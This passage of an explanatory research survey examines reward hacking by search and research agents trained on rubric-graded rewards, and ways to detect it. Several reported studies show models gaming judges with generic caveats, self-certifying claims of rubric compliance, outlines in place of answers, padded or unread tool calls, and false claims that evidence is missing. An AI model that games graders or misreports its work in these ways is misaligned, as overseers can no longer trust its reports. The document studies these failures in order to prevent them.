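The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming only the topic earned nothing, so the judge did not credit every superficial addition. The researchers did not test a generic caveat, which would probably earn credit under a broad criterion such as "states limitations" but not under one that specifies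 the limitation.

To fix this, they sort the criteria into a few groups and credit a group only if the response meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as "delays urgent care" that cancels the credit. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. Appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, although that score was partly due to conservative answers that left out much of what the rubric required.

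The damage also depended on the subject. In writing and dialogue, judges without a rubric mostly preferred the model trained on the ordinary weighted sum. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons and another in about 90%. We therefore can't infer from the medical result how much worse research reports would get.

Grouping could backfire for caveats. Suppose the ten criteria form two groups, each worth 0.5 and containing four content criteria and one caveat criterion. A report that meets all four content criteria in one group and two in the other, but has no caveats, now scores zero. Adding one generic sentence on limitations completes the first group and raises the score to 0.5, five times as much as the sentence added before. The failure clause is more promising. It could apply two of the tests for a useful caveat by canceling a group's credit if the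 caveat would fit any report or if the conclusion ignores it.

### What a weak judge lets through

Even a well-written criterion helps only if the judge applies it accurately. Developers often train with a cheap judge because it has to grade every attempt. To measure the effect, Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by weight, a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. In medicine, the share rose from 39% to 65% under GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% under GPT-OSS-120B.

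They then classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 32.9% of them, the criterion had two parts and the response met only one. In another 21.1%, the judge had checked only that the response was on the right topic. Both errors would favour performative caveats. The first could lead a judge to credit "names a gap and the evidence that would close it" to a report that only names a gap, and the second could lead it to accept any sentence about limitations. The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many errors, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

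In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the same divergence during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded the same responses to a separate test set. Both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. Greater strictness could explain why Sonnet's scores were lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

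Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step and grade every attempt at a question on the same remaining criteria. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns its reward only some of the time. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

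Yang, Guo and colleagues also report results for the science benchmark's "limitation" criteria. The stronger judge accepted 52.4% of these as met at the end of the 8B run without dropout, and 64.8% at the end of the run that left out half the criteria. The 4B model showed no such gain, going from 51.0% to 50.5%. Each figure comes from a single run.

Dropout probably would not remove performative caveats. If five of the ten criteria in the example are left out at random, both caveat criteria disappear in only 22% of steps, so generic caveats still earn some reward in the other 78%. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tested dropping similar criteria together, which would raise the chance of losing both caveat criteria to about half, and found that it worked better than dropping criteria independently. But caveats take almost no effort to write, and dropout makes their reward less regular without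 making it negative.

### Responses that certify themselves

A model can also earn credit by stating that it has met the rubric. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. One version first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize the score, and then went through reinforcement learning. When this version was asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the judge gave full marks to a response in which it described a derivation without giving one, claimed to have written at least 7,000 words, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria."

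After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for typical phrases flagged such claims in 75.2% of this model's responses. Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that supported each content criterion. The average score over all responses fell from 0.83 to 0.42, and checking the quotations lowered it to 0.40. The judge could therefore recognize most of the empty claims, but its original instructions did not require it to.

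The model's training before reinforcement learning also mattered. In another version, the model wrote its own answers during the first stage and learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions. The same search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and regrading them lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the first version learned to claim compliance from the answers it imitated, and that reinforcement learning then amplified this tendency.

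In a further run, the larger model had no instruction to maximize the score. After reinforcement learning, many of its responses described what an answer should contain instead of answering, which is closer to a performative list of open questions. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, the model wrote that one should "discuss the performance implications" and provide a quantitative example, and it received full marks. A simple rule flagged 42.6% of responses as possible outlines of this kind, and stricter grading cut the average score from 0.68 to 0.36.

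Requiring the judge to quote its evidence works well against responses that promise content they don't contain, because the judge has nothing to quote. It would not work against a generic caveat. If the criterion is "states limitations", the judge can quote "further research is needed" as its evidence. Nothing in the search supports the caveat, but the judge cannot detect that from the report alone, however carefully it reads.

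### Testing one bias at a time

In ordinary training, a judge may have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a bias deliberately. They gave Qwen3-4B a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature (self-praise, certain words, a phrase of blessing or a particular format). They also tracked the score without the bonus.

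In six of eight runs, the model learned to produce the rewarded feature while its score excluding the bonus stagnated or fell. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model learned to use the favoured words by about step 116, but self-praise only by step 478. The model trained on the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for one trained without a bonus.

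Wang, Hao and colleagues found that models learned a feature sooner if it was already more common in good answers. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful responses, and self-praise was less common. They did not test caveats, but careful reports often contain them. If the pattern holds, a search agent whose judge over-rewards caveats would learn to add them fairly early.

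### Do judges like hedging?

Judges may reward hedging even when no criterion asks for it. The best evidence comes from *JudgeProfile*, in which Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes. For each attribute, they calculated how often the source dataset labelled the response with more of it as better. The labels came from people, AI models or benchmarks, depending on the dataset. They also measured how often two judges that preferred different responses overall still agreed on which one had more of the attribute.

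| Attribute | Response with more of it has the better label | Judges with different preferences agree on which has more |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 75.2% | 62.4% |
| Assertiveness | 64.9% | 85.0% |
| Acknowledged limitations | 58.5% | 92.9% |
| Hedging | 54.3% | 89.4% |

The first column shows only a weak link between hedging and the better label, since 50% would mean no link. Acknowledging limitations has a somewhat stronger link, and assertiveness has the strongest of the three. But this column uses the datasets' labels, not the judges' verdicts. Cao and colleagues estimated how much each attribute influenced a judge's choices, on a scale where the average attribute scores 1. Calibration scored 1.94, acknowledged limitations 1.04, assertiveness 0.64 and hedging 0.57. These scores measure the size of each influence but not its direction, so they don't show whether hedging made a judge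 more or less likely to choose a response.

These data give little reason to think that a general taste for hedging drives performative caveats. A criterion that explicitly asks for caveats is a more likely source. But the data cover mostly chat responses and summaries, and people may expect more caution in a research report.

The second column suggests why designers might write such a criterion anyway. They presumably want calibration, meaning confidence that matches the evidence, and it has the strongest link to the better label of the four. But judges that disagree overall often disagree about calibration too. They agree far more on which response acknowledges more limitations, so a criterion about limitations gives more consistent marks while measuring something less valuable. (The agreement figures include only cases in which both judges gave the same answer after the responses swapped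 places, and for calibration this was often not the case.)

### When the answer itself disappears

Rewarding responses for looking careful can crowd out the answer. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response, but not on correctness. They instructed the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

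On 320 test questions, the share of responses with an answer line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, and average length rose from 107 words to 193. Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and argue that not answering is the best policy under any reward of this kind. Their proof assumes that the answer line does not affect the features that earn the reward. Under that assumption, removing the line from a response leaves its reward unchanged, so the proof doesn't explain why the answers disappeared.

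The length limit may explain it. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long (a token is usually a word or part of one), but the reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. Average length grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, so many responses probably ran out of space before reaching the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this from a learned reluctance to answer, and say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle it.

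It is also unclear whether the model could still reason about the law. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but it answered only about 35 questions. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it answered five and got one right. The experiment used a single training run.

Either way, the reward caused the loss, and the proposed fixes would also apply to research reports. Sahoo and Shenk suggest penalizing a missing answer, asking for the answer first, and no longer rewarding added length once a response reaches some point below the limit. They also suggest rewarding correctness, but estimate that this reward would have to be large. Late in training, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about 2 points less than a typical response, so a smaller reward would not make a short correct answer competitive. In a report with a length limit, putting the findings before the caveats would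 at least prevent a long limitations section from crowding out the findings.

### Penalizing vague wording

Designers can also penalize hedges directly. *ClaimDiff-RL* cuts the reward by just under 10% for each uncertain phrase beyond a free allowance. Combined with the rubric above, this penalty can reward an agent for deleting real caveats. Suppose the allowance is three phrases, and a thorough report describes eight real uncertainties and meets six content criteria and both caveat criteria. The five extra phrases reduce its score from 0.8 to 0.49, a loss of more than a third. If the agent deletes every caveat, the score rises to 0.6. The shallow report with its two generic caveats stays within the allowance and keeps its 0.6, so it outscores the thorough report unless the agent removes caveats from the latter.

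A negative criterion can be more selective. Suppose the rubric subtracts the value of two criteria when a report "contains a caveat that would fit a report on any subject". The shallow report drops to 0.4, while the honest report keeps its 0.8, provided the judge can tell the two kinds of caveat apart. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the earlier project *AdvancedIF* (2025) found that models wrote long evaluations of their own work that won credit from the judge, and it proposed criteria against this.

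Designers can also specify the caveat they want. Wang, Shi and colleagues reproduce a HealthBench rubric for a question about neck pain from phone use. It subtracts five points if the response doesn't advise seeking professional help when symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse. A generic disclaimer should not satisfy this criterion. For a research report, the equivalent might be "states that none of the studies had a comparison group". To write such a criterion, the designer has to know in advance what the evidence lacks, which is feasible for a prepared training question but not for one that nobody has researched.

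A rubric that changes during training could respond to new habits as they appear. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train deep research agents, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite it for the argument that fixed rubrics can miss failures that emerge only as the model changes. If most reports in a batch started ending with the same paragraph on limitations, an updated rubric could penalize that paragraph. This would be effective against stock phrases, which are easy to spot when many reports share them.

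A penalty for generic caveats would work less well against specific caveats that are untrue. An agent penalized for "further research is needed" could learn to claim, without checking, that no study has followed the students for longer than a year. Only the agent's trajectory or another search would expose this, as with the abandoned searches in the report on school start times.

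## Checking the search record before crediting "insufficient evidence"

An effort check is a test that a grader applies to the trajectory before crediting an abstention or a caveat. The checks that require the least work only count searches, while the one that requires the most has another agent look for the missing evidence.

Suppose the report on school start times says no study has followed students for longer than a year. The trajectory shows six searches on this point, two of which nearly repeat earlier ones. The agent opened two pages, a news article and a district's press release. It never searched a database of education research or looked for later papers citing the three studies it had found. As before, it never opened the search result that mentioned a three-year follow-up, and it stopped with five calls left.

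| Effort check | Possible requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of searches | At least five | Pass (six) |
| Distinct queries | At least four | Pass (four) |
| Sources opened | At least two | Pass (two) |
| Coverage | Looked in a research database and at later papers citing the known studies | Fail (did neither) |
| Evidence reached | No search result casts doubt on the claim | Fail (one mentioned a three-year follow-up) |
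| Second searcher | Another agent, using the five remaining calls, finds no longer study | Fail (it finds the follow-up on its second call) |

The three checks that take the least work would all accept a false claim of insufficient evidence. Higher thresholds would catch this agent, but the agent could meet them with more queries and pages of the same kind.

### Why a minimum number of searches is a poor test

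A minimum query count catches an agent that gives up after one query, and software can apply it with almost no overhead. But an agent can meet the minimum by sending any queries, even irrelevant ones. The rule also requires unnecessary queries when an agent has good reason to stop early, for instance because a complete official register has settled the question.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how search effort relates to accuracy by running six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 difficult questions with a fixed corpus of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the documents relevant to each question (about six on average) and the "gold" documents sufficient to derive the answer (about three). All the agents used the same search engine and had up to 128 turns, so differences in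 what they found came from their queries.

| Agent | Correct answers | Median searches | Average share of gold documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 52.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 75.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 78.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 78.7% |

Across the six agents, accuracy tended to fall as the number of search turns rose (rank correlation −0.77), and the least accurate agent searched the most while the most accurate searched the least. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of relevant documents found in the first 25 searches. Six agents are too few for precise correlations, but comparisons within the same question point the same way. On 366 questions where some agents found a gold document and others did not, those that found one answered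 correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

Depending on the agent, between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches turned up no new relevant document, even counting any pages the agent opened afterwards. Trajectories that ended without a correct answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues caution that agents may search for longer because they are failing, so the figures don't show that extra searching causes errors. The direction of causation hardly matters for an effort check, though, because a high search count may just mean that the search went badly.

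They repeated the comparison on the open web with four agents and 200 questions. Accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of calls (0.12), so more searching again brought no clear benefit, although with only four agents this is a rough check.

The study provides less evidence about very early quitting, because these agents usually persisted. By the fifth search, GLM 5.1 had found a gold document in 51.9% of its trajectories and Tongyi DeepResearch in 28.8%. Over full trajectories, the six agents found one in 59.6% to 86.0% of cases. Stopping after a few searches would therefore have lost many answers, and requiring a low minimum number of searches could still help screen out agents that barely search.

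Rewarding a minimum could also teach an agent to use the count as its signal to stop. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, found a similar problem when they trained a small model to decide when a simulated medical interview contained enough information for a diagnosis. In the three conversations they plotted, a version trained on ordinary examples of stopping and continuing became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, apparently regardless of what the patient had said.

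Another version learned from pairs of conversations that differed only in the last question and answer. The model should stop if that exchange made a correct diagnosis much more likely, and continue if a less useful exchange took its place. After training, the model became much more likely to stop when the decisive information arrived. It made the right choice in 84.9% of 102 test conversations, compared with 56.7% for the original model.

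Liu, Qu and colleagues also studied mathematical reasoning, but not web search or abstention. A search agent that earns credit for abstaining only after five searches would have an even more direct incentive to learn the required number.

### Paying for searches only when the answer is right

A designer can reward searching without setting a minimum. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, trained an agent for search engines that are sensitive to wording, where it may have to rephrase a query many times. They add a bonus for tool calls, which include searches, reading pages and running code:

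bonus = min(0.005 × calls, 0.15) × accuracy reward

The accuracy reward ranges from 0 for a wrong answer to 0.9 for a fully correct one. A fully correct answer therefore earns a bonus of 0.045 after ten calls and 0.135 after 30. Calls beyond 30 add nothing. A wrong answer earns no bonus, however many calls the agent makes. Nong and colleagues warn that without this condition, an agent could raise its reward by making redundant searches.

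The condition stops an agent from increasing its reward by padding a search that ends in a wrong answer. But an agent that finds the right answer in ten calls can still triple its bonus by making 20 more. Like GRPO, the training method compares attempts within a group and divides by the standard deviation. If all 16 attempts in a group are fully correct, and 15 use ten calls while one uses 30, the longest gets an advantage of +3.87, provided no other penalty applies. The method also penalizes repeated content, which should discourage the crudest padding.

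The bonus also doesn't reward a diligent search that rightly finds no evidence. An agent that makes 30 sensible calls and then abstains has no accuracy reward to multiply, so its bonus is zero, just like that of an agent that quits after one call. A designer could include questions where abstaining counts as correct, but then each extra call before the abstention would earn a bonus, sensible or not.

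It is unclear how much the bonus contributed, because Nong and colleagues did not train a version without it. The trained agent outperformed the original model on all three benchmarks, scoring 59.8% against 51.1% on one of them. It averaged 54.9 calls in testing, well above the 30 that could earn the bonus. Another version with the same bonus kept all old search results in view instead of only the five most recent, and it averaged 29.5 calls, so the bonus alone does not determine how long an agent searches.

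### Counting distinct queries and opened sources

Counting only distinct queries prevents an agent from meeting a minimum search count by repeating itself. Software can detect repeats by comparing the words in consecutive queries. Liu, Zhu and colleagues counted two queries as a repeat if they shared at least 85% of their combined distinct words. With malformed calls excluded, repeats made up 5.0% of gpt-oss-120b's moves and at most 1.5% of any other agent's. Repeats are therefore a warning sign, but most poor searches would pass this filter.

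A few synonyms are enough to make a repeated query look new. A stricter filter could catch such repeats, but it would also penalize the rewording that some search engines require.

Distinct queries can also miss the answer. In one trajectory, Kimi K2.6 searched 90 times for a life skill that an author had discussed in an interview. It tried a new angle 54 times and guessed at answers such as "patience", but never identified the author. GLM 5.1 identified the author first and found the answer with 37 searches. Kimi would have passed almost any check that counts distinct queries.

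Different queries may also express the same guess. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LiveBrowseComp* that agents drew more than half of their queries from what the model already believed. An agent that expects the benefits of later school start times to fade could search for evidence of fading in ten ways and never look for a study that found the benefits last.

Counting the pages an agent opens shows whether it relied entirely on search excerpts. It can also reveal differences between agents that a search count would miss. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared seven models across 1,008 trajectories and found that they made similar numbers of searches but differed substantially in how many pages they retrieved and opened.

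Opening more documents is not necessarily better either. Tongyi DeepResearch opened the most in the BrowseComp-Plus study, 3.8 per question, but only about half were relevant. The three most accurate agents each opened fewer than two per question, and about 80% or more of those were relevant. A high minimum number of opened documents would have penalized these agents for choosing documents well.

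An agent can also open pages and ignore them. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "tool-call hacking". The agent makes the calls that its training rewards, but its reasoning does not depend on the results. To counter this, the paper's method requires the agent to say after each result whether it was helpful and, if so, to cite the relevant passages. The agent earns +1 for a well-formed, consistent statement with valid citations, and −1 for anything else.

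An agent can abstain and still satisfy this rule by calling every result unhelpful and citing nothing. Ma and colleagues therefore add a second reward that measures whether the model's judgment of a result changes when they alter the evidence. This reward is harder to earn without reading the page, but it requires running the model again on the altered text.

### Checking the places where the answer should be

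A coverage check tests whether the agent looked where the evidence would probably be if it existed. For the long-term study of school start times, these places include a database of education research, later papers that cite the known studies, and perhaps the authors' publication lists. Someone who knows the subject can write the list of places in advance, or a model can propose one for each claimed gap.

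Ten different queries to a general search engine may all miss a paper for the same reason, such as poor indexing. Failed searches in a specialist database and among citing papers are less likely to share a cause, so they are better evidence that the paper does not exist.

A thorough search can justify a stronger claim of absence only when the sources are reasonably complete. *DRNOISE* (2026) makes this a condition for some of its test questions, such as one asking which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered every shipment on time. Ruling out a supplier that seems to be missing requires a defined list of candidates and sufficiently complete records. Education research has no complete register, so even a good search can only support "we did not find a longer study in these sources".

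Evidence from another task suggests that coverage failures are common. *DoGBench* audited 1,267 attempts by coding agents to update software documentation. In 33.1%, the agent missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions. In 30.1%, it stopped at the first plausible page to edit and left other affected pages out of date. Counting searches would not necessarily reveal either problem, but checking them against a list of places to look might.

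The list also makes the check laborious. With a poor list, the check penalizes an agent for skipping irrelevant sources or credits it even though it missed the important one. If the agent can learn what is on the list, it can pass by sending one careless query to each source. The check should therefore consider whether the query could have found the study, as well as where the agent sent it.

### Checking what the search found

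One check is whether the searches returned the evidence needed to answer the question. When designers know which passages contain the answer, software can test whether the agent retrieved them. Yang and colleagues use the same information to give agents a bonus for retrieving those passages. If no one has labelled the passages, a judge model has to read the search results. If the agent retrieved the answer but still abstained, it failed to recognize or use the evidence.

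Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) checked agents' search records in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, using a framework called SeekBench. They analysed 28,493 trajectories from Qwen2.5-7B and four trained search agents, including *Search-R1* and *ReSearch*. A judge model marked whether each set of search results was sufficient and whether it was clear. A set that mixed up two films with the same title, for example, would be unclear. Results that passed both tests counted as good evidence.

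In the paper's analysis of answer timing, the trained agents answered before reaching good evidence in 76.5% of trajectories. Elsewhere, the paper reports that they answered without ever reaching good evidence in 35.3%, compared with 63.1% for the original model. These measures sound nearly identical, so the gap between 76.5% and 35.3% is hard to explain, and the exact rate remains uncertain. The underlying problem still seems real, because the trained agents answered correctly 31.6% of the time with good evidence but only 8.4% without supporting evidence.

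The same labels can be used to find trajectories in which the agent had evidence but did not answer. These made up 8.5% of the trained agents' trajectories and 3.0% of the original model's. The *Search-R1* agent had the highest rate, 18.7%. Some of these trajectories may be premature abstentions, and others may have ended before the agent gave an answer.

These figures apply only partly to abstentions because the judge is told to check whether the results answer the agent's latest query, not the original question. In the fragrance example, the passage naming Britney Spears could count as good evidence for the first query although it does not give the birthplace. Some agents that seemed to withhold an answer may therefore have lacked a fact they needed. If credit for abstentions depended on this measure, an agent could also look diligent by running easy queries that return good results.

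A check on a claimed gap should instead compare the search results with the claim. In the school report, this comparison would turn up the excerpt about the three-year follow-up, and the agent would have to open it. An agent can avoid this by searching so badly that it retrieves nothing relevant, so the search's coverage needs to be checked too. Xie, Sun and colleagues required text that exposes a flaw in the question. Their rule avoids this problem but cannot be used to confirm that a document is missing.

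Agents don't always use the evidence they retrieve. *DRNOISE* added one document that directly stated a false answer to a corpus whose records supported the correct answer. This cut the accuracy of four otherwise strong models by 66 to 88 percentage points. Agents tended to run shorter searches and cover fewer records when they adopted the false answer, but some adopted it even after retrieving decisive evidence against it.

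### Sending a second searcher

A second searcher looks for the evidence that the first agent said was missing. If it finds the three-year follow-up, that document disproves the first agent's claim, and the grader doesn't need to decide whether the agent's queries looked diligent.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that decides whether a document's central claim is real or fabricated. The judge may not call a claim fabricated just because the claim is unfamiliar. It must first search the web for the specific numbers, dates and studies, then report what it searched for and found. A second searcher could follow the same procedure before accepting that a longer study does not exist.

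This check can also estimate V, the probability that determines whether an abstention was premature. The second searcher continues from where the first agent stopped, using only the calls it had left. If the second searcher finds the answer in four of five runs, V is probably above one half, although this estimate reflects the second searcher's ability rather than the first agent's.

A failed second search is weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose the first search leaves a 30% chance that a longer study exists, and a second agent would find that study 70% of the time if it did exist. If the second agent finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11%. The drop is smaller if both agents use the same model and tend to miss the same documents.

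The BrowseComp-Plus results suggest that a different model can answer some of the questions the first model failed, but would miss many others. Kimi K2.6 failed about 256 questions, and GLM 5.1 answered 109 of them (43%) correctly. Kimi correctly answered 68 of the roughly 215 questions that GLM failed (32%). Many of these failures were wrong answers or unfinished runs, so the rates for abstentions could differ.

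The second searcher's budget matters too. *KARL: Knowledge Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), unrelated to the *KARL* of Gao and colleagues, describes a question on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early. GLM 4.5 Air used all 200 steps without producing a correct answer, while the trained agent found the answer at step 155. A grader using GLM 4.5 Air as the second searcher could have wrongly accepted a claim of insufficient evidence.

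Searching again can take as much work as the original search, or more. For a short factual question, one second search can serve every attempt in a GRPO group, because all the attempts answer the same question. Each report may claim several different gaps, so the grader may have to check only a sample. Suppose an abstention earns 0.5, the grader checks one in ten, and the second searcher exposes 80% of the premature ones it checks. Quitting early still earns a positive average reward unless exposure replaces the 0.5 with a penalty of at least 5.75. If the grader checks half of them, a penalty of 0.75 is enough. A large penalty also punishes agents that searched properly but were unlucky.

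A second searcher can't determine whether an abstention was merely lucky. If no study exists, the second searcher will find nothing, whether the first agent made one careless query or twenty good ones. An agent could also claim gaps so narrow that nobody would have studied them, such as the effect of start times on left-handed students in one district. An agent should therefore get credit for reporting a gap only if the gap matters to the report's conclusion and the agent made a reasonable search for evidence.

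### Who applies the check

A judge that sees only the report cannot tell whether the agent ran a search or only claimed to. The sentence "We searched three research databases and found no study that ran longer" reads the same either way. A criterion that rewards describing the search would therefore make the problem worse, because the agent could meet it without searching.

The software that runs the searches should supply the record. It receives every query and returns every result, so it can log them without relying on the agent's account. It can also count searches, detect repeats and list the pages the agent opened. A judge needs the queries and results themselves to assess coverage and evidence. The agent's reasoning is less reliable because it may describe findings the agent never saw.

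Some evaluations already check more than the report. The judge that Fei and colleagues used could open logs and data files. *MiroEval* (MiroMind Team, 2026) examined the research process of 13 systems on 100 tasks. It checked whether findings from the process appeared in the report and whether the report's content could be traced back to the process, and found a significant gap in traceability. Untraceable content may still be true, since it may come from the model's training, but a claim that the search found nothing deserves no credit if the log contains no such search.

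In the BrowseComp-Plus study, a typical run ended with 52,000 to 86,000 tokens in the agent's context, depending on the agent, most of them from search excerpts. To limit the reading, a grader could use software to reject abstentions that followed almost no searching, give a judge only the queries and results relevant to the claimed gap, and have a second searcher check a random sample of those that pass.

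## Testing agents with the evidence deleted and restored

A second searcher's failure to find evidence doesn't prove that the corpus lacks it. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing the evidence themselves. They choose questions whose supporting passages they know, run the agent on each question with and without those passages in the corpus, and compare how often it abstains. An agent that can tell when evidence is missing should abstain much more often when the passages are removed.

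*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives an example in which one passage names Mara Lin as the founder of Cedar Museum and another gives Lin's birthplace as Bellhaven. With the second passage removed, the agent replied that the evidence identified the founder but not the birthplace. Across four kinds of edit that changed what the evidence supported, the agent responded correctly 69% of the time on average.

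### Detection and caution

The basic measure is

difference = abstention rate with the evidence deleted − abstention rate with it in place

Three imaginary agents show how to read it.

| Agent | Abstains with evidence in place | Abstains with evidence deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Good detector | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Honest but poor searcher | 70% | 100% | 30 points |

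On deleted-evidence questions alone, the coin-tosser looks almost as careful as the good detector, even though it doesn't detect whether the evidence is there. The poor searcher abstains exactly when it fails to find the supporting passage. Since it finds the passage only 30% of the time, its difference can't exceed 30 points. The measure therefore combines the ability to find evidence with the willingness to admit that it is missing. We would need the trajectories to tell how many of the poor searcher's abstentions were premature when the evidence was in place.

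The same difference can also mean different things at different rates. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use signal-detection theory to separate a model's sensitivity, meaning how well it tells two situations apart, from its criterion, meaning how readily it gives one response instead of the other. Applied to abstention, with D for the rate when the evidence is deleted and I for the rate when it is in place, the formulas are

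sensitivity = z(D) − z(I)

criterion = −½ × (z(D) + z(I))

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The coin-tosser has a sensitivity of 0 and the good detector about 1.5. A rise from 1% to 11% gives 1.1, while a rise from 45% to 55% gives only 0.25.

Training can change the criterion without improving sensitivity. Dong and colleagues showed this with questions about whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a dry or damp room. They adjusted the internal activations of four models to change how readily they acted, then trained each original model to imitate its adjusted version. This training shifted the criterion but did not significantly change sensitivity. A reward for abstaining could likewise increase abstention on questions whose evidence was deleted simply by increasing it on all questions.

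### A small difference and a large one

Yang and colleagues ran the paired test on 1,114 multi-step questions, using a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages. Agents could make four searches, each returning three passages. Every model's abstention rate was only 5 to 10 percentage points higher with the evidence deleted. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 49.2% of the deleted-evidence questions across both test sets, which implies a rate of roughly 39% to 44% with the evidence in place.

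Poor searching explains part of this result. The model answered fewer than a fifth of the questions correctly when the evidence was available, so the deletion often removed passages it would not have found anyway. But an honest agent that found so little would have abstained on most questions in both conditions. This model answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly, judged by exact match, when the evidence was available.

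In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) found much larger differences. Their system lets a research group search its own collection of papers. They asked 50 biology questions, each depending on a single paper, then repeated them after removing the source papers.

| Model | Abstains with paper in place | Abstains with paper removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 30% | 86% | 56 points |
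| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 92% | 50 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34% | 80% | 46 points |

Qwen3.6 answered 32 of the questions correctly with the papers in place. With the papers deleted, it abstained on 28 of those 32, answered one correctly and got three wrong.

The differences therefore don't have to be small, but the comparison doesn't show why some are larger. These models are mostly larger than Qwen2.5-7B, and questions that depend on one paper may be easier to answer by searching. The software also helps by alerting the model when a search has failed to find the source, and by requiring the component that reads papers to quote a supporting sentence or abstain.

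The abstention rates of 30% to 42% with the paper available are still high. On a larger set of 199 questions whose sources were all in the collection, Qwen3.8 left 55 unanswered when it had no web access. With web access, it answered 41 of those 55 correctly. Many of the original abstentions may have been premature, or the agent may have made a reasonable search of the collection and still missed the evidence.

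### Training on altered copies of the corpus

Yang and colleagues propose ECHOSPEC, a training method meant to stop agents from answering when the evidence is missing and from believing false claims that many pages repeat. They call these repeated claims echoes. ECHOSPEC trains the agent on the same questions with different versions of the corpus, so that the correct output depends on what the corpus contains.

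One question asks when the person for whom William Flannery worked as an architect entered the publishing business. The agent must identify this person as William Randolph Hearst, then find the passage that gives the year, 1887. The article that identifies Hearst is a "bridge" article, and the passage with the year is the primary evidence. The five transformations would apply to this question as follows.

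| Transformation | Change to the corpus | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Add paraphrases of the primary passage | 1887 |
| Inject | Add echoes claiming that the year was 1890 | 1887 |
| Consistent | Add the same echoes with 1887 instead | 1887 |
| Rewrite | Edit the primary passage to say 1890 | 1890 |
| Delete | Hide the primary passage and others that reveal the answer | Abstain |

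The true and false echoes differ only in the answer, so the agent can't learn to spot false ones by their style.

Hiding the primary passage may not be enough, because other passages can contain the same answer. To check for leaks, Yang and colleagues query the search engine with the question, with the article's title plus the answer, and with the hidden passage itself. They examine the top 30 results and hide related passages that contain the answer. They repeat this until a round finds no more leaks, and discard the question if that doesn't happen within four rounds. A passage that ranks below the top 30 for all of these queries could still turn up when an agent words its query differently.

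Deletion must also remove the evidence from every place the agent can find it. Fischer and colleagues' original deletion procedure missed a second index, made of short excerpts, and this invalidated the test until they noticed. They now confirm before each run that the papers are present in one version and absent from the other.

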